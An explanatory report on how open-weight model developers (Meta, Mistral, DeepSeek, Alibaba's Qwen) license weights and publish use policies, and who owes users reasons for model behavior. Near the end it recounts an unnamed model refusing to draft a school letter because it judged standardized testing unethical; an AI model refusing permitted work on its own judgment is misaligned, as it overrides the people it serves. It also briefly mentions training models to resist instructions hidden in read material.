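# Open-weight AI models, acceptable use policies, and who owes reasons for model behavior

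## Who shapes an open-weight model's behavior, and what it means to owe reasons

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it. Most developers hold back the training data and training code, so specialists distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team in China have all released open-weight language models.

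A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can monitor how customers use the model and change it quickly, but a company that releases its weights can't do either for the copies other people run. Those people retrain the model, rent it out and build products on it, so several organizations may have shaped the answer a user of one of those products gets. If the model refuses, or its answer is slanted or dangerous, it is not obvious which of them should explain why.

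### From the developer to the user

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, mapped the organizations involved after a workshop it held with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides them into four layers: the developer, the fine-tuner (which it calls a "model adapter"), the hosting service and the application developer, or deployer.

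A hypothetical case shows what each can change. A pharmacy chain's website has a chat assistant built on an open-weight model. A customer asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to a pharmacist. Where did that refusal come from?

It may go back to the developer, the organization that trained the model and released its weights. Developers choose the training data, and some filter it with later misuse in mind. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman 2024) cites OpenAI's report that it reduced the inappropriate erotic content in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 is a closed model, but developers of open ones can filter in the same way. After the main training run, the developer trains the model further to behave like an assistant instead of just continuing a text. This stage is called post-training. A common method is reinforcement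 learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Meta wrote that it used this method on Llama 2 to reduce, among other things, unqualified medical, legal and financial advice. A model's default behavior is what it does when nobody downstream has changed it, and the pharmacy's customer may have encountered that default.

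Or the refusal may come from a fine-tuner, meaning anyone who changes the released weights by training them further on new data. Fine-tuning can add a refusal the developer never intended or remove one the developer deliberately put in. Partnership on AI points out that it can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the fine-tuner's intent and how well they do the job.

Hosting services differ in how much control they have over a model's use. Some only store the weights for download, so they can take a model down but can't see what people do with the copies. Others run the model on their own machines and sell access to it. Meta lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Hugging Face and Groq among the companies that host or distribute Llama. A host that runs the model can monitor traffic and suspend accounts, which in Partnership on AI's view gives it powers much like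 a deployer's.

The deployer is whoever puts the model into a product, here the pharmacy chain. It can write a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, with an instruction to refer all questions about doses to staff. It can also install an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer and blocks some. Meta offers a model called Llama Guard for this job. Neither tool changes the weights, so the pharmacy can remove either one at any time.

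Last comes the user, who controls only what she types. (If she downloads the weights and runs them at home, she becomes a deployer herself, and possibly a fine-tuner too.)

The customer reads the same polite sentence whichever of these organizations caused it, and even the pharmacy may not know which one did. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hidden heritage" problem, in which developers often train on text or feedback from other models and rarely disclose this in any standard way. A model's manner of refusing may therefore come from a different company's system, and nobody downstream can tell.

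Partnership on AI stresses that the steps from developer to user can run in parallel or repeat, that some models are never fine-tuned, and that one company may occupy several layers. It also notes that a developer cannot in practice shut down the systems that others have built on its released weights. The map records what experts at a 2024 workshop agreed on and does not measure who actually changes what. It does show the risk that, with so many organizations involved, each can assume another has dealt with the problem.

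### The documents that travel with the weights

Open weights usually come with a license, which is the legal permission to use, copy, change and redistribute them. A permissive license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, contains no use restrictions. A behavioral-use license also grants broad rights, but it forbids listed uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same bans. The main examples are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL).

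An acceptable use policy (AUP) lists what a model's users must not do with it. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* introduces its list with the words "You agree you will not use, or allow others to use". Developers try to make such a policy binding by writing it into the license or the terms of service. Those who build on the model can then adopt the policy for their own users. The developers of Bode, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, did this with Meta's policy, replacing Llama's name with Bode's. The only reason the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* gives is that Bode came from Llama 2.

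A model card is a page published with a model that describes its intended uses, tests and limits. Klyman points out that a card is not an enforceable contract, so listing a use there as out of scope does not prohibit it. Some developers also publish a suggested system prompt, which a deployer can adopt, edit or discard.

A model behavior policy states what the model itself should do, may do and should refuse. The best-known example is the Model Spec from OpenAI, a company that built its business on closed models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior".

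People easily confuse this last document with an AUP. As Klyman distinguishes them, an AUP sets rules for users, while a model behavior policy sets rules for the model. In Meta's AUP for Llama 2, for example, users promised not to use the model in operating heavy machinery where that could endanger life or limb. Klyman imagines a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Meta could plausibly claim a breach, since the policy doesn't define heavy machinery. But the ban governs the company's conduct, and Llama 2 would presumably still write the commands. Conversely, many developers train their models to answer politely but leave users free to generate rude text.

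The two sorts of rule can overlap, because a developer can build its use policy into the model. Klyman describes two ways to do this. The developer can train the model to refuse forbidden requests, or run a safety classifier (a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) on the output as the model produces it. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use a classifier. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but a fine-tuner can undo that training.

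A use policy doesn't help the customer at the pharmacy much. A clause against unqualified medical advice restricts what the pharmacy may do with the model, but it doesn't explain where the model draws the line between giving a general caution and suggesting a dose, or why anyone drew it there.

Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85% had an explicit license and 21.2% had an AUP. They chose not to count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen as an AUP because neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would nearly double the share of models with an AUP. Permissive licenses, which contain no use restrictions, covered 61.4% of the models.

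They did not count model behavior policies. The evidence on those policies is older and covers open and closed developers together. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing whether models follow their developers' specifications, cites a 2023 survey in which three of ten leading developers disclosed what they permitted, restricted and prohibited. Six months later 12 of 14 did so, but that count relied on reports the developers had compiled themselves, and few published anything detailed.

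### What it means to owe reasons

A duty to give reasons requires whoever makes rules for other people to say why, in a form those people can examine and challenge. If a housing office under this duty turns down a claim, it has to tell the claimant why, for example that the form arrived after the deadline. The claimant can then check the date and appeal.

Lawyers developed the idea of owing reasons mainly for public officials. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency that issues a rule to publish a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2020) explains that courts will strike down an agency decision that lacks an acceptable reason. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw treats the right to reasons as a common feature of administrative law in the United States and the European Union. The right is not universal, even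 against governments. *The age of reasons* (Dobson, 2007) suggested that, without a statute, public bodies in England might have no firm general duty to explain their decisions, only a growing expectation that they would.

Deeks collects several arguments for requiring officials to give reasons, some of them practical. An official who must write down her reasons tends to deliberate longer and finds it harder to act from pure self-interest. Courts and legislators get something to review. Reasons also bind the person who gives them, because a reason is usually broader than the decision it supports. A housing office that rejects one claim for lateness has more or less committed itself to rejecting the next late claim too, and people can hold it to that. Eidelson, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, adds that voters can judge an administration by the reasons it has had to state. Mashaw makes the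 moral argument, in a passage that Kochan (2026) quotes, that authority without reasons treats a person as a "mere object" of power and not as someone able to think for herself.

These duties do not generally apply to private companies. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies, and constitutional due process restrains the state. A developer need not explain why its model will not write a certain kind of joke, just as a shop need not explain why it dropped a brand. Legislators have made exceptions for particular industries and have recently placed some documentation duties on AI developers, but publishing a model does not create a general duty to give reasons.

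*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) starts from the claim that AI systems already govern people, because they rank speech, filter job applicants and influence what people are likely to find out. Private firms write the rules for these systems, and the rules affect the public although no public body authorized them. On this view, good performance is not enough, since people also ask what right someone has to set the rules. Abiri's evidence is social media, which let far more people publish while users and governments kept disputing the power of a few companies to decide what others would see. An earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), argued for extending public oversight to private AI developers, although constitutional duties traditionally apply only to the state.

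Abiri asks developers to give reasons for their rules. They would publish a plain-language rulebook, keep a log of changes, and attach a short statement of reasons when a change alters the balance between competing aims. This is a more modest demand than explaining every output, which may be impossible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that technical methods for explaining what a model did are often unreliable.

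Open weights fit this argument awkwardly. Abiri distinguishes opacity caused by the models' complexity from opacity caused by the firms' secrecy. Publishing weights reduces the secrecy, but access to billions of parameters does not give people reasons for a model's behavior, and the training data usually stays private. Klyman sees some benefit in open models without use restrictions, because downstream developers can then choose their own policies and adapt the model to them. The more they do so, the weaker the original developer's claim to have made the rules. Abiri borrows from the philosopher Seth Lazar the principle that those who "design and deploy" such systems owe explanations to the people subject to them. That principle works well enough when one company does both, but the designer and deployer of an open-weight model may not know of each other.

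Once a fine-tuner and a deployer have changed how a model behaves, who owes the people it affects reasons for that behavior? And can the terms that developers attach to their weights, which are mostly lists of what users must not do, contain such reasons at all?

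## What Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen publish with their weights

All four developers have now released models under a permissive license, either Apache 2.0 or MIT. Meta was the last to do so, in August 2026, and its Llama models still carry custom terms. Those terms are detailed, so they are a good place to start looking for reasons for model behavior.

### Llama 4: a license with a policy inside it

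Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is a contract that a person accepts by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model. Meta lets her use, copy, distribute and modify the weights worldwide for free, and she owns her modifications. She must include a copy of the agreement with whatever she distributes and prominently display "Built with Llama". If she uses Llama or its outputs to train another model and distributes it, that model's name must begin with "Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask for a separate license, which Meta can refuse at its "sole discretion".

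One clause of the agreement requires the licensee to follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy and makes that policy part of the contract, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The agreement itself does not list banned uses. The policy is on a separate web page, and the clause gives its address but no date or version number. Anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the license, and Meta may then terminate the license and require them to delete the model. Whether Meta could enforce this against a stranger with a copy of the weights is a separate question. Meta used the same clause in its *Llama 3.2 Community License*.

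The policy for Llama 4 has five headings. Licensees must not:

- break the law or violate other people's rights
- help with activities that risk death or bodily harm
- intentionally deceive others
- fail to tell end users about known dangers of their AI system
- connect Llama 4 to third-party tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes

The first three contain most of the detail, with examples ranging from terrorism and human trafficking to spam, fake reviews and passing off Llama's output as a person's work.

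Under these rules, the pharmacy chain from the earlier example couldn't let its assistant practice medicine without a license or pretend that a human pharmacist had written the answers. It would also have to warn customers about any dangers it knew the system posed. The policy doesn't require deployers to tell users anything else about the system, so the chain wouldn't have to explain to a customer why the assistant wouldn't give her a dose.

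Meta has changed the list between versions. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* had no rule about third-party tools. It also did not ban acting to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", as the Llama 4 policy does. In the Llama 4 policy, Meta also added the US statutes on biological and chemical weapons to the paragraph on military uses and rewrote the rule on private information. The policy does not explain any of these changes.

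The ban on removing safety measures matters most here because it is the only part of the policy that protects the model's behavior as well as restricting the user's. The license lets a fine-tuner modify Llama 4 freely, but if she deliberately trains away its refusals, she has probably broken the policy. If she makes it ruder or more formal, or limits it to one topic, she probably hasn't. Meta doesn't define "safety measures" or list the ones it built in, so a fine-tuner who wants to comply has to work out which refusals Meta intended as safety measures and which are unintended results of training.

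The policy explains its prohibitions in two sentences, which say that Meta is "committed to promoting safe and fair use" and wants everyone to use Llama 4 safely and responsibly. The policy's headings explain a little more. For example, the ban on operating heavy machinery falls under activities that present a risk of death or injury, so a reader can see what Meta was worried about, but not why it chose a ban over, say, a requirement for human supervision.

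### How Meta interprets its own rules

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* defines some of the policy's terms and applies them to examples. In the clearest example, an electric company that manages the grid for the City of Burlington is considering using Llama to help manage it, and Meta says the policy prohibits this. Meta also says that companies specially certified under German law as operators of critical infrastructure may use Llama for other work, but that no certification allows them to use it to run the infrastructure itself.

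This helps a licensee understand what the rule covers, but it doesn't explain why the rule exists. The Burlington company would learn that it can't use Llama on the grid, but not whether Meta is concerned about the model's error rate, its vulnerability to attack, or Meta's own exposure to lawsuits.

Meta's policy bans disinformation under the heading "Intentionally deceive or mislead others", but its FAQ defines disinformation as false or misleadingly presented information that is intended to mislead people "or does". Read literally, that definition covers an honest mistake that misled someone, which conflicts with the heading's requirement of intent.

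The FAQ also comes closest to a general justification. In it, Meta describes the license as balancing open access against protections that help address potential misuse, and says the restrictions help ensure responsible use.

Meta invites researchers, universities, government agencies, their partners and any other organization with a prohibited or unclear use to email a detailed request for an exception, and promises to consider requests "on a case-by-case basis". The FAQ includes no criteria for granting an exception, no deadline, no promise to explain a refusal, and no mention of a public record of past decisions. An applicant who is turned down may well get a good explanation by email, but the next applicant would have no way to find it. The process is also open only to people who want to use the model, which excludes the pharmacy's customer, who wants to know about a rule that someone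 else applied to her.

### Who the European exclusion covers

Meta's Llama 4 policy also has a restriction unrelated to how people use the model. It withholds the license's basic grant of rights from individuals domiciled in the European Union and from companies whose principal place of business is there. People often call this a ban on Llama in Europe, which overstates the restriction.

The EU exclusion applies only to multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, ptrdvn asked whether the same clause in the Llama 3.3 policy applied to the 70-billion-parameter model, which handles only text. Meta's account began its reply by confirming that the model was text only. The distinction is less useful for Llama 4 because both released models, Scout and Maverick, accept images.

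Second, the exclusion leaves end users alone. The FAQ works through several cases:

- A company based outside the EU may sell a product built on these models to customers inside it.
- It may have staff in its EU office do the development work.
- An EU resident employed by such a company may use the models for her job but not for her own projects, unless she does so as the end user of somebody's product.
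- A non-EU subsidiary of an EU company may use the models, but its European affiliates may not take part in developing or distributing anything with them.

So a pharmacy chain headquartered in Lyon could not build its own assistant on Llama 4, although a competitor in Boston could build one and offer it to customers in Lyon. The French chain could buy a finished assistant from an American supplier. The exclusion determines who may deploy the model, and therefore who sets the system prompt and filters, while leaving the same model available to end users. Neither the policy nor the FAQ contains a reason for it, even though this is the restriction that most plainly treats people differently according to where they live.

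The exclusion is also fairly new. The FAQ places it in the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, but the Llama 3 policy does not include it.

### What Meta tells the model

The license and the policy say nothing about how Llama 4 should answer a question. Two other documents come nearer to it.

The Llama 4 model card includes a suggested system prompt, which Meta offers as a template for developers to adapt. The prompt instructs the model to be companionable and confident, to match the user's tone, to avoid lecturing people about politeness, and not to refuse political prompts. These are rules for the model itself, and Meta, unusually, explains them. It reports in the card that a system prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The explanation is brief and covers the prompt as a whole, but someone who finds the model too chatty can see that Meta intended this and roughly why.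 If a deployer discards the prompt, neither the rules nor the explanation applies.

The other is the account of safety training. Klyman noticed that the risks Meta wanted to reduce through human-feedback training, as listed in its technical report on Llama 2, correspond closely to the uses banned in that model's license. Meta seems to have used the same list to tell users what not to do and to decide what the model should refuse. Klyman found a similar link at Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for unhelpful refusals, it counted a prompt as unsafe if it violated its use policy.

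If developers generally work this way, an acceptable use policy is better evidence about a model's behavior than it first appears. A user whose request is refused can check the list and make a decent guess about which item it triggered. But the guess would be weak for borderline requests. The Llama policy forbids unlicensed medical practice but not general health information, and Meta hasn't published where the line between them falls in the training data.

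### Muse Glimmer: Meta adopts a standard license

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that runs on a good laptop. Meta used distillation, training the model to imitate Muse Spark, a larger proprietary Meta model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) confirmed that the license is Apache 2.0, which the developer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

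Apache 2.0 has no user threshold, no naming rule, no European exclusion and no list of banned uses. If the Boston pharmacy let an assistant built on Llama 4 diagnose illnesses, it would violate Meta's terms as well as any law on medical practice. With Muse Glimmer, only the law would restrict that use, and the Lyon pharmacy could build the same assistant.

Most of the explanation is therefore in the model card. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for the compressed version, lists as out of scope anything illegal and any use "prohibited by the Apache 2.0 License terms". The second category adds almost nothing. Meta also refers readers to a Usage Policy, but the Apache license doesn't incorporate it, so the license doesn't bind users to it as the Llama license bound them to the Llama policy.

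On the model's own behavior the card is more informative, though only up to a point. Meta describes three kinds of safety training:

- examples of correct behavior, including cases where the model must respect limits on its tools or resist instructions hidden in the material it reads
- reinforcement learning that penalized "policy violations" and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests
- synthetic data that taught the model to recognize sensitive information and share as little of it as possible

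Meta used a policy, written or unwritten, to decide what counted as a violation. Meta's card lists the topics the policy covered, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible action, but not the rules, so a deployer can't look up which actions Meta considered irreversible.

Meta's card for Muse Glimmer reports results on two safety benchmarks. On one of them, CI Memories, the model had a violation score of 26.4, against 12.1 for Google's Gemma 4 and 53.4 for Qwen3.6 (lower is better). A deployer can use these scores to compare how often the models go wrong by the benchmark's standard. But the scores don't show what Meta thinks the model should do in a given case, so a deployer who sees a violation can't tell whether the model broke Meta's rule or followed it.

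Meta leaves nearly everything else to deployers. It recommends that they add their own guardrails, test the model in the setting where they will use it, and require human confirmation before the model takes irreversible actions. It says the model is not for people under 18, and that anyone who deploys it where minors may use it is responsible for assessing the risks. The argument for this is that the deployer knows the setting and Meta doesn't.

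Meta also explained why it was opening its models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Anyone can examine and dispute that reason, but it does not explain why the model behaves as it does.

### Muse Spark Open: custom terms return

Meta said in August that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. In early September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model's weights too, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

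Meta released the weights promised in August, announcing them on October 15, 2026, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), relaying a SiliconANGLE report, describes the model as Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training for use outside the controls of Meta's own services. So the public weights differ from the model that Meta's customers had been using.

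Meta explains that difference, which is unusual among these documents. It writes that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it added the safety training for that reason. This implies that Meta expects deployers to leave out some of the protections it runs on its own servers, and that it tried to build a substitute into the model. Users could reasonably ask what this training makes the model refuse, and Meta refers them to test results in the model card and a fuller evaluation report it plans to publish.

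The second qualification is the license. Muse Spark Open comes under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use the model for free. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, the main condition applies to any business that, together with its affiliates, had more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past 12 months. It must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model or its outputs through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model over the internet. Developers may still use the model to train smaller ones. The article says Meta set the threshold to stop cloud competitors from profiting freely from its research spending.

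The threshold is far lower than Llama's 700 million monthly users, but it applies only to selling access to the model. A mid-sized hosting company would certainly need Meta's permission, while a pharmacy chain with billions in sales that runs Muse Spark Open for its own customers might not, depending on how the license treats an assistant inside a shop's website.

Meta's licensing in 2026 therefore varies by model. The company gave its small model the most permissive terms, put a revenue condition on the large one, and kept its strongest models on its own servers. Commercial interests explain this pattern better than safety does, because a company worried chiefly about misuse would have little reason to base its terms on the host's revenue.

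### Mistral: restrictions on commerce

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 license in September 2023. In the model card for the version trained to follow instructions, Mistral warned that the model had no moderation mechanisms and invited the community to help find ways to add them.

Mistral released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 under its own Research License. People could modify the weights and use them for research and other non-commercial purposes, but a business had to buy a commercial license to deploy the model. The obvious reason for this rule is that Mistral wanted to be paid. These terms restrict use in a different sense from Meta's, since a hospital and a casino would have needed the same paid license, and a hobbyist who generated spam for fun would not have breached a specific ban on spam.

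Mistral released Mistral Small 3 under Apache 2.0 in January 2025 and announced that it would gradually move its general-purpose models away from the research license. It released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025.

Mistral has a list of forbidden uses, but it applies to customers of its API and other services. Someone who downloads Apache-licensed weights and runs them on her own computer isn't using those services, and the Apache license doesn't refer to the list. A request that could get an API customer's account suspended may therefore break no contract when someone types it into a local copy.

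Mistral's suggested system prompts are its nearest equivalent to rules for the model. The prompt for Mistral Small 3 instructs the model to admit when it lacks information instead of making something up, and to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Most users could guess the reasons for these instructions, which cover the behavior people are least likely to complain about. The prompt doesn't specify what the model should refuse.

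### DeepSeek: a list of bans, then none

DeepSeek went from a behavioral-use license to a permissive one within about a month. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 under a license it had written the year before, modeled on the RAIL family. The list of banned uses was attached to the license itself, whereas Meta's is on a separate web page. DeepSeek's list included any military use, exploiting minors, spreading verifiable falsehoods to harm others, and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights.

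DeepSeek gave its reasons in the preamble, in language taken largely from the RAIL licenses. It said that large models may do great good, but that people worry others will misuse them, either because of the models' technical limits or for ethical reasons. The listed bans allow the developer to act when someone misuses a model. This justification is longer than Meta's, and it explains why a license would contain bans, but it doesn't explain any particular ban. For example, the rule against fully automated decisions would affect banks, insurers and welfare offices, but DeepSeek didn't say what harm the rule was meant to prevent.

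In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, under the MIT license. DeepSeek dropped the attachment and expressly allowed people to use R1 to train other models. In March it released a new version of V3 under the same license. As of October 2026, Financial Express describes DeepSeek's models as still carrying permissive, MIT-style terms with no revenue ceiling.

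DeepSeek also released several smaller R1 models, which it made by training other companies' models on R1's output. The one exception is the models built from Llama, which remained subject to Meta's Llama license, as DeepSeek acknowledged in the model card. Someone who downloads one of these gets reasoning behavior from DeepSeek and a list of banned uses from Meta, and neither company explains the combination.

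DeepSeek advised against using a system prompt with R1 and recommended putting every instruction in the user's message. A deployer who followed this advice would leave the default behavior in place and would have no document from DeepSeek describing what that behavior was meant to be.

### Qwen: a policy most users will not find

Alibaba's early Qwen models came with the Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users had to request a license for commercial use, and licensees could not use the model to improve other language models. Neither term concerns harm to the public. Klyman (2024) therefore listed a model with this license among foundation models that had no acceptable use policy. Most models on that list had standard licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT.

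Alibaba then moved to Apache 2.0 in stages. In September 2024 it released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under that license, but kept custom terms for the largest model (72 billion parameters) and a research license for one small model. When Qwen3 came out in April 2025, all the open models in the series were under Apache 2.0.

Alibaba also publishes the separate Usage Policy that Chae and colleagues left out of their count. Nothing on the download page mentions it, and no clause in the license makes it apply to deployers. It may bind people who use Alibaba's own services, much as Mistral's list does.

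Qwen2.5 also has a default system prompt, which the software inserts if the deployer writes none. It identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud, and contains no rule about what to refuse.

The documents compare as follows.

| Release | License | Use restrictions | Part of the license? | Rules for the model itself | Reasons stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Llama 4 Community License | Long list of banned uses; 700 million user threshold; EU exclusion for multimodal models | Yes, the list by reference | Suggested system prompt | General: safe and responsible use; fewer false refusals for the prompt |
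| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None in the license; the card mentions a Usage Policy | No | Topics of safety training, without the rules | General advice on risk |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Model License | Separate agreement to sell API access above $20 million in revenue | Yes | Extra safety training | Open weights carry their own considerations |
| Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | Mistral Research License | No commercial use without a paid license | Yes | None in the license | None for model behavior |
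| Mistral Small 3 (January 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None; usage policy covers Mistral's services | No | Suggested system prompt | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek's own license | Attached list of banned uses | Yes, as an attachment | None | General: concern about misuse |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | MIT | None | Not applicable | None; advice to avoid system prompts | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | Qwen License | 100 million user threshold for commercial use | Yes | One-line default system prompt | None |
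| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None; separate Usage Policy | No | None | None |

The license column varies widely, but the last two columns barely change. When a developer drops its list of banned uses, users lose the only detailed public clue to what it trained the model to refuse, and nothing in these releases replaces that clue.

### Three attempts to count

Researchers have tried to measure these documents in bulk, and each count answers a different question.

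Klyman coded 30 developers' policies into 127 distinct restrictions. Developers of open models had an average of 24.5 restrictions each, and developers of closed models had 20. Open developers may have longer lists because they can't monitor how people use their weights and so try to cover everything in advance, while closed developers can suspend accounts as problems arise.

The averages cover only developers that had written a policy, and Klyman listed models without one separately. They also depend on how finely a policy divides up the same conduct. Meta's ban on "Any other criminal activity" could cover more than a dozen specific items, but it seems to count as a single entry. The count also dates from April 2024, before DeepSeek and Meta released models without such lists.

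Chae and colleagues counted models instead of developers and found that 106 of 500 (21.2%) had an AUP. Adding the Qwen models would bring the total to about 202, or 40%, so the result depends heavily on whether to count a policy that nobody who downloads the model would come across. The lower figure is more realistic for a person trying to find out which rules apply to her. The sample dates from January, so it couldn't include Muse Glimmer.

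According to the two counts, open developers that restricted use published long lists of restrictions, but most of the models people downloaded came with no such list.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other institutions, scores companies on what they disclose, with a point for each question they answer well enough. Three of the questions cover the developer's policy for the model's behavior, the characteristics of the model's responses, and its system prompt. These questions come closer than the other two counts to covering the documents a user would need when puzzled by a model's behavior.

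However, a company can earn a point on this index by disclosing a practice without justifying it. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* includes an item on whether a company trains its models on data from its own products. Meta got the point by stating that it had trained Llama 4 on sources including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI, and it didn't have to defend the practice. Similarly, a company could do well on the behavior-policy item by listing what its model refuses, without giving any reasons.

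The index also scores one flagship model per company, and for Mistral it scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights the company had not released. Mistral's score therefore reflects what the company tells customers who rent a closed model, and it does not apply to the files that come with Mistral Small or Mistral Large.

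## The view that deployers owe the reasons

Arthur Mensch, the co-founder and chief executive of Mistral, said in October 2023 that "the responsibility for the safe distribution of AI systems lies with the application maker". Mistral had just released its first model, and critics had found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said at a conference, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). (The headline uses "developers" to mean deployers, the companies that build products on a model.) He thought the safest design was a model that can answer anything, which the company building the product then instructs about what it may answer.

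Mensch described Mistral's models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", and pointed out that people write both useful software and malware in programming languages. Nobody expects Python's designers to justify what a particular program does. Whoever wrote the program decided that and has to explain it. By the same logic, a customer who wants to know why a pharmacy's AI assistant wouldn't tell her a dose should ask the pharmacy.

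The comparison has a weak point, and the word "almost" may be there to acknowledge it. Python does nothing until someone writes a program, whereas a chat model answers questions even if no deployer has given it instructions. People who think developers still owe reasons base their case on this default behavior.

Meta divides responsibility in much the same way, but by contract. Under the license on Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* download page, the licensee is "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the model, and must cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over that use. In its description of the model in Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta also lists safety tools, including Llama Guard, that deployers "should deploy" alongside the model, and says its own demonstration apps include them by default. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* points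 deployers to advice on every stage from fine-tuning to launch.

These statements are about safety and liability, and in them neither Mensch nor Meta says that a deployer must explain its rules to users. That is a natural inference, though, because if the deployer decides how the model should behave and answers for the results, it is in the best position to explain why.

### The deployer knows the setting

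Mistral's usual argument is about context. In Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the announcement of a moderation model, the company observes that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. The argument runs as follows:

1. The right behavior depends on the product and the people using it.
2. A developer that publishes weights can't know what products others will build.
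3. The deployer does know, and can act on that knowledge through the system prompt and filters.
4. A good reason for a rule says why the rule suits the people it applies to, so the deployer is the one who can give it.

Suppose the pharmacy tells its assistant to refer all dose questions to staff because staff can check what else a customer is taking. The customer can examine that reason, and might reply that the maximum dose is already printed on the packet. Meta could not have offered this reason because it didn't know about the pharmacy. It could only have said that medical answers are risky in general.

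The third step is weaker than it looks, because a deployer that knows its customers may still know little about the model. If the refusal came from Meta's training and the pharmacy never asked for it, the pharmacy can tell the customer that the model refuses but not why.

Mensch's bomb example is also a hard case for the argument. A model that can answer questions about explosives in detail has legitimate uses, such as training people to clear mines, but the argument relies on a deployer to restrict the model in other settings. A person who runs the model at home is her own deployer, and if she wants the instructions, she won't write a rule against them.

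In practice, developers don't leave everything to the deployer. Meta assessed Muse Glimmer for chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rated each one moderate or lower, although the model fell outside Meta's framework for frontier AI. OpenAI tested how gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for sorting content, behaves as a chatbot. The model isn't meant for chat, but the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* explains that OpenAI ran the tests because anyone with the weights could use it that way. Both companies took some responsibility for cases where there might be no careful deployer.

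### No company should choose for everyone

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a more political argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published alongside Muse Glimmer. He writes that "Humanity is not a monoculture." People weigh important tradeoffs differently, he argues, and no training method can make one model agree with opposing values at once. Whoever sets the rules for a single dominant model therefore puts some people's values above others'. He adds that the history of democracy and economics has produced no single objective answer about the best life, so people should decide for themselves.

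His example is an unnamed leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Readers can't check the story without knowing the model or the prompt, but the complaint is easy to understand. Testing policy is the school's decision, and a company that trains its model to overrule the school should justify that. A company that doesn't train its model to take a position on testing has less to explain.

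Mensch applies this argument to countries. According to TubeGraph's written summary of his interview with the venture capital firm Redpoint, he thinks countries gain confidence and control when they can run and modify a model themselves. If a few companies only rent out access, countries depend on rules made elsewhere.

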